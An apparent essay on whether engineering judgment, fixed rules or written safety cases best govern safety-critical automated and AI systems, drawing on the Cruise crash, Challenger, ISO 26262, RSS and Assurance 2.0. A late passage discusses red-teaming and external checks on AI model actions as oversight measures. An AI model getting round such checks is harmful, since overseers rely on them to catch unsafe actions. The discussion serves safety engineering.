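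Vincenti's history supports Davis in one respect. Engineers had no scientific theory for identifying which quantities mattered to pilots, and they needed the pilots' trained sense of a good airplane to have something to compare their measurements with. But once they had a number, designers could rely on it for much of what had previously depended on a pilot's opinion. Engineers can come to use a rule for something that took judgment a decade earlier, at least when the technology stays similar enough for the rule to keep working. Engineers who build driverless cars are still at an early stage of this process.

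### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The published version of the technical analysis leaves out many details. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favorably as possible, but they contain enough detail to reconstruct what the car did.

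At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

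The car moved because Cruise had programmed it to. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes software that detected a collision and chose a response based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was. Pulling over was a reasonable aim, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Koopman suggests that Cruise may also have been under pressure to clear the road quickly, because its stranded cars had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism.

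The software then applied this rule to wrong information. Just before the impact, the laser sensors it relied on to locate the woman detected only her raised leg, so it placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already there, but because of a map error the software didn't register this, and the car drove on. It stopped only when the woman's body made a wheel begin to slip. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. One of its side cameras captured her legs throughout.

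Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. This is the best evidence in the case for Davis's view. Cruise's software could not reason from the rule's purpose, but a driver who understood that pulling over is meant to reduce danger would have seen that it made no sense when a pedestrian had just disappeared in front of the car.

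But a different rule would have prevented the dragging too. Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless systems and wrote an update that, the company reported, would have kept the car still. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Supporters of fixed rules can therefore argue that the problem was Cruise's particular rule.

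The reply is that someone had to see the need for a better rule before the crash, and experience on the road was unlikely to reveal it. Cruise estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so the expected number of such collisions was between about 0.05 and 0.5. Engineers would probably have had to anticipate the case by asking what the car would do if it lost track of someone it had just hit.

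The people at Cruise didn't show good judgment either. Koopman reports that staff called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian in such a crash. Unlike Davis, he concludes that developers' subjective views about which scenarios are reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. Before either vehicle hit the woman, the Cruise car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted she would be gone in time. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to keep the pedestrian safe. Following this old, simple rule by slowing down would have given the car more time to react to what came next.

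Cruise also had a written playbook for serious incidents. At least one employee told the law firm that staff had abandoned it that night because it took too much manual work. Managers concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the company left it out of the one-day report it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The law firm listed "mistakes in judgment" among the causes. A fixed rule that the company must report every movement of a car after an impact would have worked better than its managers' discretion did.

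### Whether a program can judge

Davis also claims that no computer program can exercise judgment, at least as long as programs consist entirely of algorithms. He allows that a program can sometimes substitute for judgment. His example is chess programs that beat people by calculating far more moves, while human players recognize patterns and consider only a few options. In 2011 he wrote that nobody had yet devised an adequate program for playing the human way.

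In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described a neural network that played fast chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, after training on the evaluations of a conventional chess program. Learned systems now also do open-ended engineering work. Given a loose description of a piece of software, they choose a design, write the code, test it and revise the plan when it fails, though nobody wrote rules for making those choices.

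Davis's examples support the claim that judgment differs from following a procedure that someone could state for the problem at hand. A learned system doesn't follow such a procedure either, so his argument gives no reason to think that it can't judge. Taken literally, his claim does exclude learned systems, because a neural network runs on an algorithm that multiplies and adds numbers. But that algorithm isn't a procedure that an engineer could follow to decide how to design a program. Brain cells also obey the laws of chemistry, and nobody infers from this that engineers merely follow rules.

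AI systems that learn from examples are good evidence that written rules are not enough. In the 1980s, companies tried to capture specialists' knowledge in expert systems, which were programs made of hand-written rules. The Dreyfuses predicted that these would fall short of real experts, and programs that learned from examples eventually went much further. Kant thought the great benefit of examples was that they sharpen judgment. The Dreyfuses took neural networks more seriously than expert systems, but in 1988 they doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it had something like human needs and a human body.

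The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith has a different objection, which doesn't depend on how a program works. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers do extremely well, from judgment, which he describes as deliberate thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He counts machine learning as reckoning. In his view, someone with judgment cares whether a description of the world is true and takes responsibility for getting it right. He argues that current methods don't lead to judgment, but not that a machine could never have it. The Cruise car illustrates the difference, because it acted on data that placed the woman at its side, whereas a driver would have got out to look.

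It's hard to say what evidence would count against Cantwell Smith. Learned systems can now check their work against test results and correct it, which is at least part of what a responsible engineer does. If his point is that a system without commitment will fail in situations nobody foresaw, then better systems could prove him wrong. If a system could behave exactly like a committed engineer and still lack judgment, the difference might matter morally but wouldn't make its bridges less safe. On Davis's definition, a system that reliably acted as competent engineers act would have engineering judgment, or a very good substitute for it. But success at software, where a failed test does little harm, doesn't show that a system can be trusted to decide what a car should do after hitting someone.

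Cantwell Smith's emphasis on responsibility also has a practical side that doesn't depend on what machines can do. An engineer who approves a dangerous design can lose a license or a job, and has to explain the decision to investigators and to the people it hurt. A company can't pass that obligation on to its software. Someone also has to decide whether a learned system is good enough for a particular job, and that means weighing conflicting reasons, as in any other engineering decision. The US military requires a designated official to accept a system's risk, and this requirement would make just as much sense if an AI had designed the system.

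## The case for fixed rules and numerical limits

Supporters of fixed rules can accept that someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. They object to leaving that decision to each project team, which may have to make it in private as a launch date approaches. They would rather have people decide once, before anyone knows whose product the decision will delay, and then hold every developer to it.

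Fixed rules have practical advantages over even a good engineer's judgment. Developers know in advance what they have to do, and an inspector can quickly check whether they did it. A startup has to meet the same limit as a large carmaker. A manager who wants to launch early can dispute an engineer's opinion, but not the fact that a 1.8-meter gap fails a 2-meter rule. Rules may also give better answers, since simple formulas have matched or beaten experts at prediction in many fields.

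### When a rule is worth its cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of two kinds of legal command. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers decide what it requires before anyone drives, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is what Kaplow calls a standard because a court decides afterward what it required. His standards are closer to the goals in goal-based engineering standards than to prescriptive documents such as MIL-STD-882E.

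Rules usually cost more to create than standards, since lawmakers have to investigate the question first, but they cost less to use, because drivers and courts don't have to work out what "reasonable" means each time. A rule is therefore a better investment when it will be used many times. Suppose a regulator would have to spend $10 million on research and consultation to set a minimum following distance for automated trucks. Without the rule, the developer and the regulator would spend $500,000 per new model arguing about the right distance. The rule recovers its cost after 20 models, but if only three reach the market, it costs $8.5 million more than it saves.

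Kaplow also argues that rules are more likely to affect what people do, because people can easily find out what a rule requires before they act. For safety, this probably matters more than the saving in legal costs. A developer who learns only from a court case that its trucks were following too closely learns it after a truck has hit someone.

Fixed rules can account for different conditions, although they are often criticized as crude. A two-second following gap, for example, is longer than necessary behind a slow truck on a dry road and far too short on ice. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a command is from when its content is decided. A rule's content is decided in advance, so "two seconds on dry roads and six on ice" is still a rule, even though it is more detailed than "keep a reasonable gap". Regulators can keep adding detail for as long as it is worth the effort of writing and learning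 it.

They can add it only for situations they have thought of, though, and nobody at Cruise had planned for a car that lost track of the person underneath it. Kaplow's reasoning is also a weaker argument for rules when a technology is new, because the research is expensive and the rule may go out of date before many products have used it.

### The integrity levels of ISO 26262

Carmakers already use a rule that decides how much safety work a hazard needs. It comes from ISO 26262, the industry's international standard for functional safety, which deals with dangerous malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales:

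| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | No injuries | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | – |
| Exposure (how likely the situation is) | Incredible | Very low | Low | Medium | High |
| Controllability (whether people can avoid the harm) | Controllable in general | Simple to control | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control | – |

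The standard then uses a lookup table to turn the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the table amounts to adding up the ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

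At level D, engineers design for no more than 10 dangerous random hardware failures in a billion hours of operation, whereas at level B they can allow 100.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, applied the table in 2018 to a generic lane-centering system, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. In one scenario the system steers too little on a divided highway at more than 100 kilometers an hour, and the car leaves the road and hits something solid. The crash could kill, so severity is 3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in this situation, so exposure is 4. The level now depends on the driver:

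| Assumption about the driver | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road and easily able to steer back | 1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
| Usually able to steer back | 2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| Not paying attention | 3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

The car and the fault are the same in all three rows, but each step in one rating raises the hazard one level. For a car that steers and controls its own speed under a driver's supervision, NHTSA assigned this hazard level B if the design keeps the driver engaged and level D if it doesn't. Its analysts had seen reports of drivers misusing such systems, and the research on how quickly a distracted driver recovers was inconclusive. In one study, drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, but other studies suggested that drivers need around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 100 kilometers an hour,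 a car travels about 19 meters in 0.7 seconds and 280 meters in 10 seconds.

Exposure is also open to interpretation. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that engineers can measure it either by how often a situation occurs or by its share of operating time. For example, a commuter might spend 20 seconds of a 40-minute drive merging onto a freeway. Merging happens on almost every drive, which the standard's examples class as exposure 4, but it takes up less than 1 percent of the time, which they class as exposure 2. If the other two ratings are both 3, measuring by frequency gives level D and measuring by time gives level B.

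According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), ISO 26262 has no truly objective method of rating hazards, so the ratings depend on the experts' skill and how they picture the situation, and are sometimes inconsistent. The industry has responded with more rules. The German carmakers' association publishes a catalog of exposure ratings for common driving situations. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), published by the vehicle engineering society SAE, provides a method and worked examples for collisions caused by faults in systems that control a vehicle's motion.

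With training, experts can rate hazards fairly consistently. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial projects and had two safety engineers review each one. The engineers agreed on about 90 percent of them, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Agreement may be lower in ordinary projects, because these engineers had practiced on the same difficult examples beforehand and every case concerned the same malfunction, a car that drives its wheels when it shouldn't.

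The researchers also gave the cases to nine language models. The models often described the hazards plausibly but rated them badly, and the most accurate one reached the right level in only 53 percent of cases. Of the hazards that experts had placed in levels A to C, the models classified 15 percent as needing only ordinary quality management, and this rose to 41 percent when they were told to write out their reasoning first. Newer models may do better, but the results suggest that rating is the difficult part, since the lookup afterwards is trivial.

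The table is still useful even though its inputs are judgments. It guarantees that two companies with the same ratings get the same level. It also narrows disagreements, because a reviewer who thinks a hazard should be level D has to say which of the three ratings is wrong and can ask for the evidence behind it. A manager can still get a lower level by pressing the team to rate controllability as 1, but the rating then appears in a document that an investigator can read.

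### A formula for following distance

Some rules use measured quantities instead of ratings. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, and they wanted to express in mathematics the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. A car can try never to cause a crash, for example by leaving enough room to stop if the car in front suddenly brakes, but it can't guarantee that it will never be in one, because the cars around it may drive into it.

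The formula for that gap assumes that everything goes badly at once. The front car brakes as hard as it can. Before the rear car responds, it is still accelerating as hard as it can, and when it finally brakes, it does so only at the lowest rate it can be relied on to achieve. The safe gap is the distance the rear car covers before it stops, minus the distance the front car covers:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

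| Term | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Smallest safe gap between the cars | to be calculated |
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *w* | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| *t* | Time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Highest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | Lowest braking rate of the rear car | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Highest braking rate of the front car | 8 m/s² |

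If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero. With the values in the table, the calculation goes as follows:

1. During the half second before it brakes, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 meters and speeds up to 21 m/s.
2. It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 meters to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 meters.
4. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 meters.

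If the engineers are confident that the rear car will always brake at 6 m/s² or more, its stopping distance in step 2 falls to 36.75 meters and the safe gap falls to 22.0 meters. At this speed, the new gap is only 1.1 seconds, compared with almost exactly two seconds for the first gap, which is what many drivers learn to leave.

A computer can check many times a second whether a car is obeying a rule like this, and investigators can check again from the car's records after a crash. Mathematicians can also prove what the rule guarantees, which they couldn't do for an instruction to keep a reasonable gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formal proof that two cars driving in the same direction won't collide if the rear car keeps the RSS distance and responds as RSS requires.

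Exact rules can still contain mistakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the original formula compares only where the two cars end up, so it can miss a collision on the way there if the rear car has better brakes than the front one. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 5, with the other values unchanged. The formula gives −2.2 meters, so it requires no gap. But when the rear car starts to brake, it is traveling at 21 m/s and the front car has already slowed to 17.5. The rear car gains about 2.9 meters on the front car before their speeds match, so the cars would collide if the gap were any smaller. Koopman and his coauthors published a corrected formula. Because the original was explicit, other people could find the mistake and fix it for everyone, which would have been much harder if each company had relied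 on its own engineers' sense of a safe distance.

The inputs are harder to set. The front car belongs to a stranger, and Koopman and colleagues list things that could raise its braking rate, including better tires, upgraded brakes and even the strength of the driver's leg. The rear car may brake worse than expected because its brakes have overheated, its tires have worn down or it has just driven through a puddle. Slopes and bends also matter. Entering the worst imaginable value for every input would make the car useless on a dry, flat road, because it would always leave enough room for an icy hill.

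They suggest dividing the operational design domain into small sets of conditions, each with its own values. Engineers could then prove that the gap is safe within each set. The uncertainty would then be whether the car has correctly recognized which conditions it is in. If it mistakes an icy road for a wet one, it will apply the wrong rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and his coauthors accepted that the formula couldn't determine its own input values and wanted companies to settle them with regulators, preferably early. If each company chooses its own values, competition rewards optimistic assumptions. A company that assumes its cars brake at 6 m/s² can let them follow other vehicles at little more than half the distance of one that assumes 4 m/s². Its cars will fit into traffic more easily and leave less room for others to cut in, so passengers may prefer them. If a regulator fixes the values, companies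 can compete by building better brakes instead, provided the rule credits improvements they can demonstrate.

### Who sets the limits

A developer that sets its own limits also has an interest in setting them loosely. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers are doing this and weakening limits that other industries took decades to establish. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, and are mainly concerned with military uses.

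They take their model for setting limits from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the field of risk analysis. Starr suggested that the risk nuclear power poses to any person should be no higher than the risks people ordinarily accept in daily life, which he put at about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risks and let the public decide, through its institutions, which are acceptable. He saw experts doing both as a sign of an autocratic society.

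Engineers then turn society's limits into requirements for particular systems. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, a scale used outside the car industry for functions that must work on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. A function at the lowest level may fail on 1 to 10 percent of demands, and one at the highest level on at most 1 in 10,000. If each landing counted as a demand, Dietterich's runway detector, with a failure probability of about 6 in 1,000, would reach only the second-lowest of the four levels.

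Khlaaf and Myers West contrast these levels with the statements AI developers make in their safety policies, which promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. One such statement is that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". The policies don't say how unlikely a catastrophe has to be or exactly what counts as one, so nobody can test the claim. They also object that developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" without the limits that normally come with them. A military buyer who sees these terms may wrongly assume that the system meets the usual requirements.

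Khlaaf and Myers West's evidence consists mostly of how developers and governments define and use these terms. It supports the charge that numerical limits are missing and that companies are filling the gap themselves. It is weaker evidence that AI systems in general fail more often than established limits allow, since the paper doesn't systematically compare measured failure rates with those limits. The numbers in an integrity level also depend on a particular function with a clear definition of failure, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have. Khlaaf and Myers West would reply that this is a reason to assess each use separately and to keep systems that can't meet the limits out of critical roles.

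The more difficult disagreement is about what to compare AI with. Some advocates of numerical limits reject average human performance as the threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. But if automated trucks killed half as many people as the drivers they replaced and still exceeded a regulator's failure limit, keeping them off the road would lead to more deaths. A limit on the trucks' own failures doesn't account for those deaths unless the regulator considers them when setting it.

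Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that societies can take years or decades to agree on such limits, and they want existing standards to apply until then. Under their approach, people would still have to judge how much harm is acceptable, but legislatures, courts and the public would do so instead of the companies.

### The Challenger launch

The best-known argument for taking some decisions away from managers comes from spaceflight. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. In the cold, a rubber O-ring had failed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

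NASA had classed the O-rings in the shuttle's booster joints as "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that there was no backup and that a failure could destroy the vehicle. After a flight in 1985, engineers found erosion on the secondary O-ring of a nozzle joint, a sign that the primary one had failed. That July, NASA placed a launch constraint on the flights that followed, which required someone to resolve the problem or formally waive the constraint before each launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had both imposed the constraint and "regularly waived" it.

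The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that the cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a joint had flown before. The overnight forecast was well below freezing. Mulloy objected that they were trying to create a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its recommendation. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, records that company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay. *What Caused the Challenger Disaster?* (Teitel, 2018) also describes public pressure to go ahead.

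The engineers' judgment was right, but they had no rule to back it up. They couldn't prove that the seals would fail, and the managers wanted proof before they would delay. If NASA had adopted a minimum temperature for the joint months earlier, the engineers would only have had to check the temperature, and the managers would have had to break the rule openly to launch. The limit of 53°F was rough, since it was the lowest temperature in past experience rather than a known point of failure, but it would have prevented the launch.

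The launch constraint supports the case for rules less well, because it was already in place and didn't stop any launches. According to the Commission, NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the flaw in the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Each waiver followed a flight that had returned safely, so the waivers would have seemed more reasonable as they accumulated.

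A rule with no waivers would be impractical, since NASA would have had to ground the shuttle for every minor mismatch between the paperwork and the hardware. But NASA could have let only someone who wasn't responsible for the launch schedule waive the constraint, and required that person to report each waiver to senior managers. The US military's rule on software analysis has a similar weakness, since how well it protects people depends on the official who can accept the risk of skipping the analysis.

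### Whether rules can cover learned components

The most serious technical objection is that existing rules were written for a kind of system that engineers are no longer building. According to *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), traditional safety engineering assumes that a person can take over if the system fails, that the system behaves the same way each time and so can be tested, that it works in a well-defined setting, and that engineers have a complete and correct specification before anyone uses it. An automatic emergency brake based on machine learning can break all of these assumptions. It has to act faster than a person could take over, its behavior on new images is hard to predict, and it has no complete specification.

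Several parts of ISO 26262 fit automated driving systems badly. Schildbach notes that the standard was written mainly for functions that become safe when they switch off. A car can do without cruise control, but an automated car can't stop steering on a freeway. Controllability also means little without a driver. NHTSA found no clear guidance on this and gave the most highly automated vehicles a controllability rating of 3 throughout. This removes one judgment but pushes most serious hazards toward level D.

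ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, and a car can be dangerous when everything works as designed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that even the world's most functionally safe vehicle could crash into everything because of bad decisions in its code. No malfunction explained the Cruise crash, so perfect compliance with the standard might not have prevented the dragging.

Engineers can put the fixed rule outside the learned component. A neural network can propose a maneuver, and a simple program can block any maneuver that would bring the car closer to another vehicle than the RSS distance. This check doesn't depend on how the network reached its decision, and engineers can verify the program by ordinary methods. This is probably the most promising way to apply exact rules to machine learning, but it works only if the program has the correct positions of other cars and people. Those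 positions usually come from more learned software, which processes data from cameras and other sensors. A distance check would have been little help to the Cruise car because its software had the woman's position wrong.

Standards bodies are also writing rules for learned components. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly and with less agreement than a full international standard. It adds to ISO 26262 and to a companion standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage their training and test data as carefully as other safety-related parts of the design, and keep monitoring the system in use.

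In 2025, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission were also still drafting ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions across industries. It builds on a technical report from 2024 that sorts AI components partly by how far existing safety standards can cover them. Engineers can develop some components under those standards as they are. Others need additional measures, and for a third group no known set of measures is enough. A classification like this could eventually attach fixed consequences to each class, as the integrity-level table does.

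These documents address part of the objection, because they prescribe work that suits machine learning, such as checking whether the training data cover the operating conditions. But ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify how many images of pedestrians at night are enough, or a single acceptable error rate for all detectors. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer sets those targets for the particular vehicle and argues, with evidence, that the AI component meets them.

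## The case for judgment written down as a safety case

A developer that sets its own targets under ISO/PAS 8800 still has to convince other people that the targets are good enough. Supporters of safety cases want engineers to justify all their important judgments to others by writing down what they concluded, what evidence they used and why the evidence supports the conclusion. Anyone who disagrees can then point to the step they think is wrong. Supporters accept that no rule will settle some decisions, but they don't think a regulator or a passenger should have to trust a decision just because an expert made it.

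### From Toulmin's model to UL 4600

The structure of a modern safety case owes much to Stephen Toulmin, whose theory of argument Davis considered as a possible account of judgment. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin modeled reasoning on the law courts rather than mathematics. In his best-known example, someone claims that a man called Harry is a British subject and offers as evidence that Harry was born in Bermuda. If a listener asks why that matters, the speaker gives a warrant, a general statement that justifies the step from the evidence to the claim. Here the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and the nationality laws back it up. The speaker says only that Harry is "presumably" British, because a rebuttal is possible. Both his parents may have been foreigners, or he may have become an American.

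Engineers often leave out the warrant. A company might report that its trucks have driven a million miles without killing anyone and conclude that they are safe. The evidence may be true, but the unstated warrant is that a million miles without a death shows a truck is safe enough. Few people would accept that if they saw it written down, because human drivers in the United States cover roughly 80 million miles for each death.

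Safety cases developed in British industry. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases to a regulator. In the 1990s, British researchers drew on Toulmin to give these documents a more explicit structure. The consultancy Adelard developed a notation of claims, arguments and evidence. Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation, which shows the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, which is the same role as Toulmin's warrant.

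UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies this approach to driverless vehicles. It lists topics that the safety case must cover, along with many hazards and common mistakes to consider, and developers can leave some of these out if they give a good reason. Someone independent of the project must assess the case. After launch, the developer has to keep collecting data that could show that a claim in the case is false. The standard sets no required test mileage or crash rate, which leaves room for new designs but also means that two companies can comply while holding different ideas of what is acceptably safe.

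### A small example

Suppose a hospital wants to use software that looks for bleeding in head scans and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. The main danger is that the software misses a bleed and the scan then waits behind others. This hospital and its figures are invented, but the case has the usual parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For at most 1 in 1,000 patients with a bleed, the software will miss it and the scan will then wait over an hour |
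| Sub-claim 1 | The software misses at most 5 percent of bleeds |
| Evidence for 1 | It missed 18 of 600 bleeds in the hospital's past scans (3 percent) |
| Sub-claim 2 | At most 2 percent of the scans it doesn't flag wait over an hour |
| Evidence for 2 | In a trial, 140 of 10,000 unflagged scans did (1.4 percent) |
| Argument | 2 percent of 5 percent is 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000 |

The measured rates look comfortably safe, since 1.4 percent of 3 percent is only about 0.4 in 1,000. But the team can multiply the rates only if a missed bleed is no more likely to wait than any other unflagged scan. A member of the night staff doubts this. At night the hospital uses an older scanner with less sharp images, and only one radiologist is on duty, so the software may miss more bleeds just when the queue is slowest. A reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument is called a defeater. To investigate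 this one, the team splits its data:

| | Bleeds missed | Unflagged scans waiting over an hour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9 of 450 (2%) | 44 of 8,800 (0.5%) | 0.1 in 1,000 |
| Night | 9 of 150 (6%) | 96 of 1,200 (8%) | 4.8 in 1,000 |

A quarter of the bleeds arrive at night, so the overall figure is about 1.3 in 1,000. The top claim was false even though all the evidence for it was accurate.

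In response, the hospital changes the system to move any scan still unread after 40 minutes to the front of the queue. In a new trial, none of 600 unflagged night scans waits over an hour, which suggests a true rate below about 0.5 percent. Even at 0.5 percent, the overall figure would fall to about 0.15 in 1,000. The new rule can let an old scan delay one that the software has flagged, so the case needs another sub-claim to cover that hazard. The team also has to watch for model updates by the supplier, which Lee and colleagues note may happen without the system owner's control. After such an update, the 600 test scans would be evidence about software the hospital no longer uses.

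### Assurance 2.0

The hospital's first argument failed because it depended on a condition that nobody had written down. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, developed a method called Assurance 2.0 partly to expose such gaps. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) summarizes the method and applies it to AI.

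An Assurance 2.0 argument uses only five kinds of step. Engineers can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim with an equivalent one, split a claim into parts, calculate a result, or bring in evidence. In nearly every step, the sub-claims together must guarantee the claim above them. Any condition that guarantee depends on becomes a side-claim that needs its own support. The hospital would have had to add the side-claim that missed bleeds wait no longer than other unflagged scans, and somebody would probably have asked for evidence of it.

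Engineers using this method also distinguish what a test measured from what they want to conclude. The hospital measured 18 misses in 600 old scans, but it wants to know about future patients, so it needs a reason to think their scans will be similar to the old ones. Engineers then ask how strongly the evidence favors the claim over its opposite. Suppose the team considers miss rates of 5 percent and 15 percent equally likely. If the software finds all the bleeds in a demonstration with 10 of them, that result is about three times as likely under the lower rate (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) as under the higher one (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). The team should then be about 75 percent sure of the lower rate, and more than 99 percent sure if the software finds 50 out of 50. A thousand healthy scans without a false alarm would be almost no evidence about the miss rate, because software that misses many bleeds could pass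 that test too.

Reviewers can attach an objection, called a defeater, to any part of the argument. The developers must then refute it, change the system or the argument, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so later reviewers can see which objections others have already considered. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, also describes a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false.

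Bloomfield and Rushby accept an argument only if they can't conceive of any new information that would change their minds. This standard is demanding, but it depends on what the assessors can imagine. A team that had never worked a night shift might have been satisfied with the hospital's first argument. Assurance 2.0 therefore structures and records judgment but still requires it.

### What AI developers could borrow

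Bloomfield and Rushby organize their advice to AI developers around four questions: what the system is, how good it has to be, how its criticality should affect development, and how much people should trust it.

Like the Carnegie Mellon chapter, Bloomfield and Rushby argue for a wide system boundary that includes users and the way the system receives updates. Experience in aviation suggests that the worst mistakes come from defining the problem badly. They report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its specification. Engineers had specified the wrong thing, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where they hadn't dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Finding such hazards takes human skill and experience, which supports Davis's view. The software's record of meeting its specification supports rules, since engineers achieved it with fairly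 elementary but disciplined methods.

Like Starr, they let society decide how good a system has to be. They mention a judgment that people will tolerate 100 times less risk of death from autonomous vehicles than from human drivers. They want developers to study ordinary uses as well as catastrophes, because a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people use the same product.

Systems that are more critical need different methods, not just more effort with the old ones. Because nobody fully understands how a large learned model works, developers rely on external tests such as red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think these tests give very low confidence. They recommend a separate check on the model's actions, like the RSS distance check. None of the company or national frameworks they examined mentioned this kind of protection. The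 frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

How much confidence a safety case must provide depends on how bad it would be to approve the system wrongly. A hospital that can spot a mistake within days and switch the software off needs less confidence than a developer whose mistake nobody could undo.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways in which the people who write a safety case can be biased. The first is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Defeaters, countercases, weighing evidence against the opposite claim, and independent reviewers with different backgrounds all help counter it. The second is a failure to consider cases that are technically just as sound but rest on different values. For example, patients might reject the hospital's one-hour limit, and no amount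 of testing would resolve their objection. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing several cases from different points of view.

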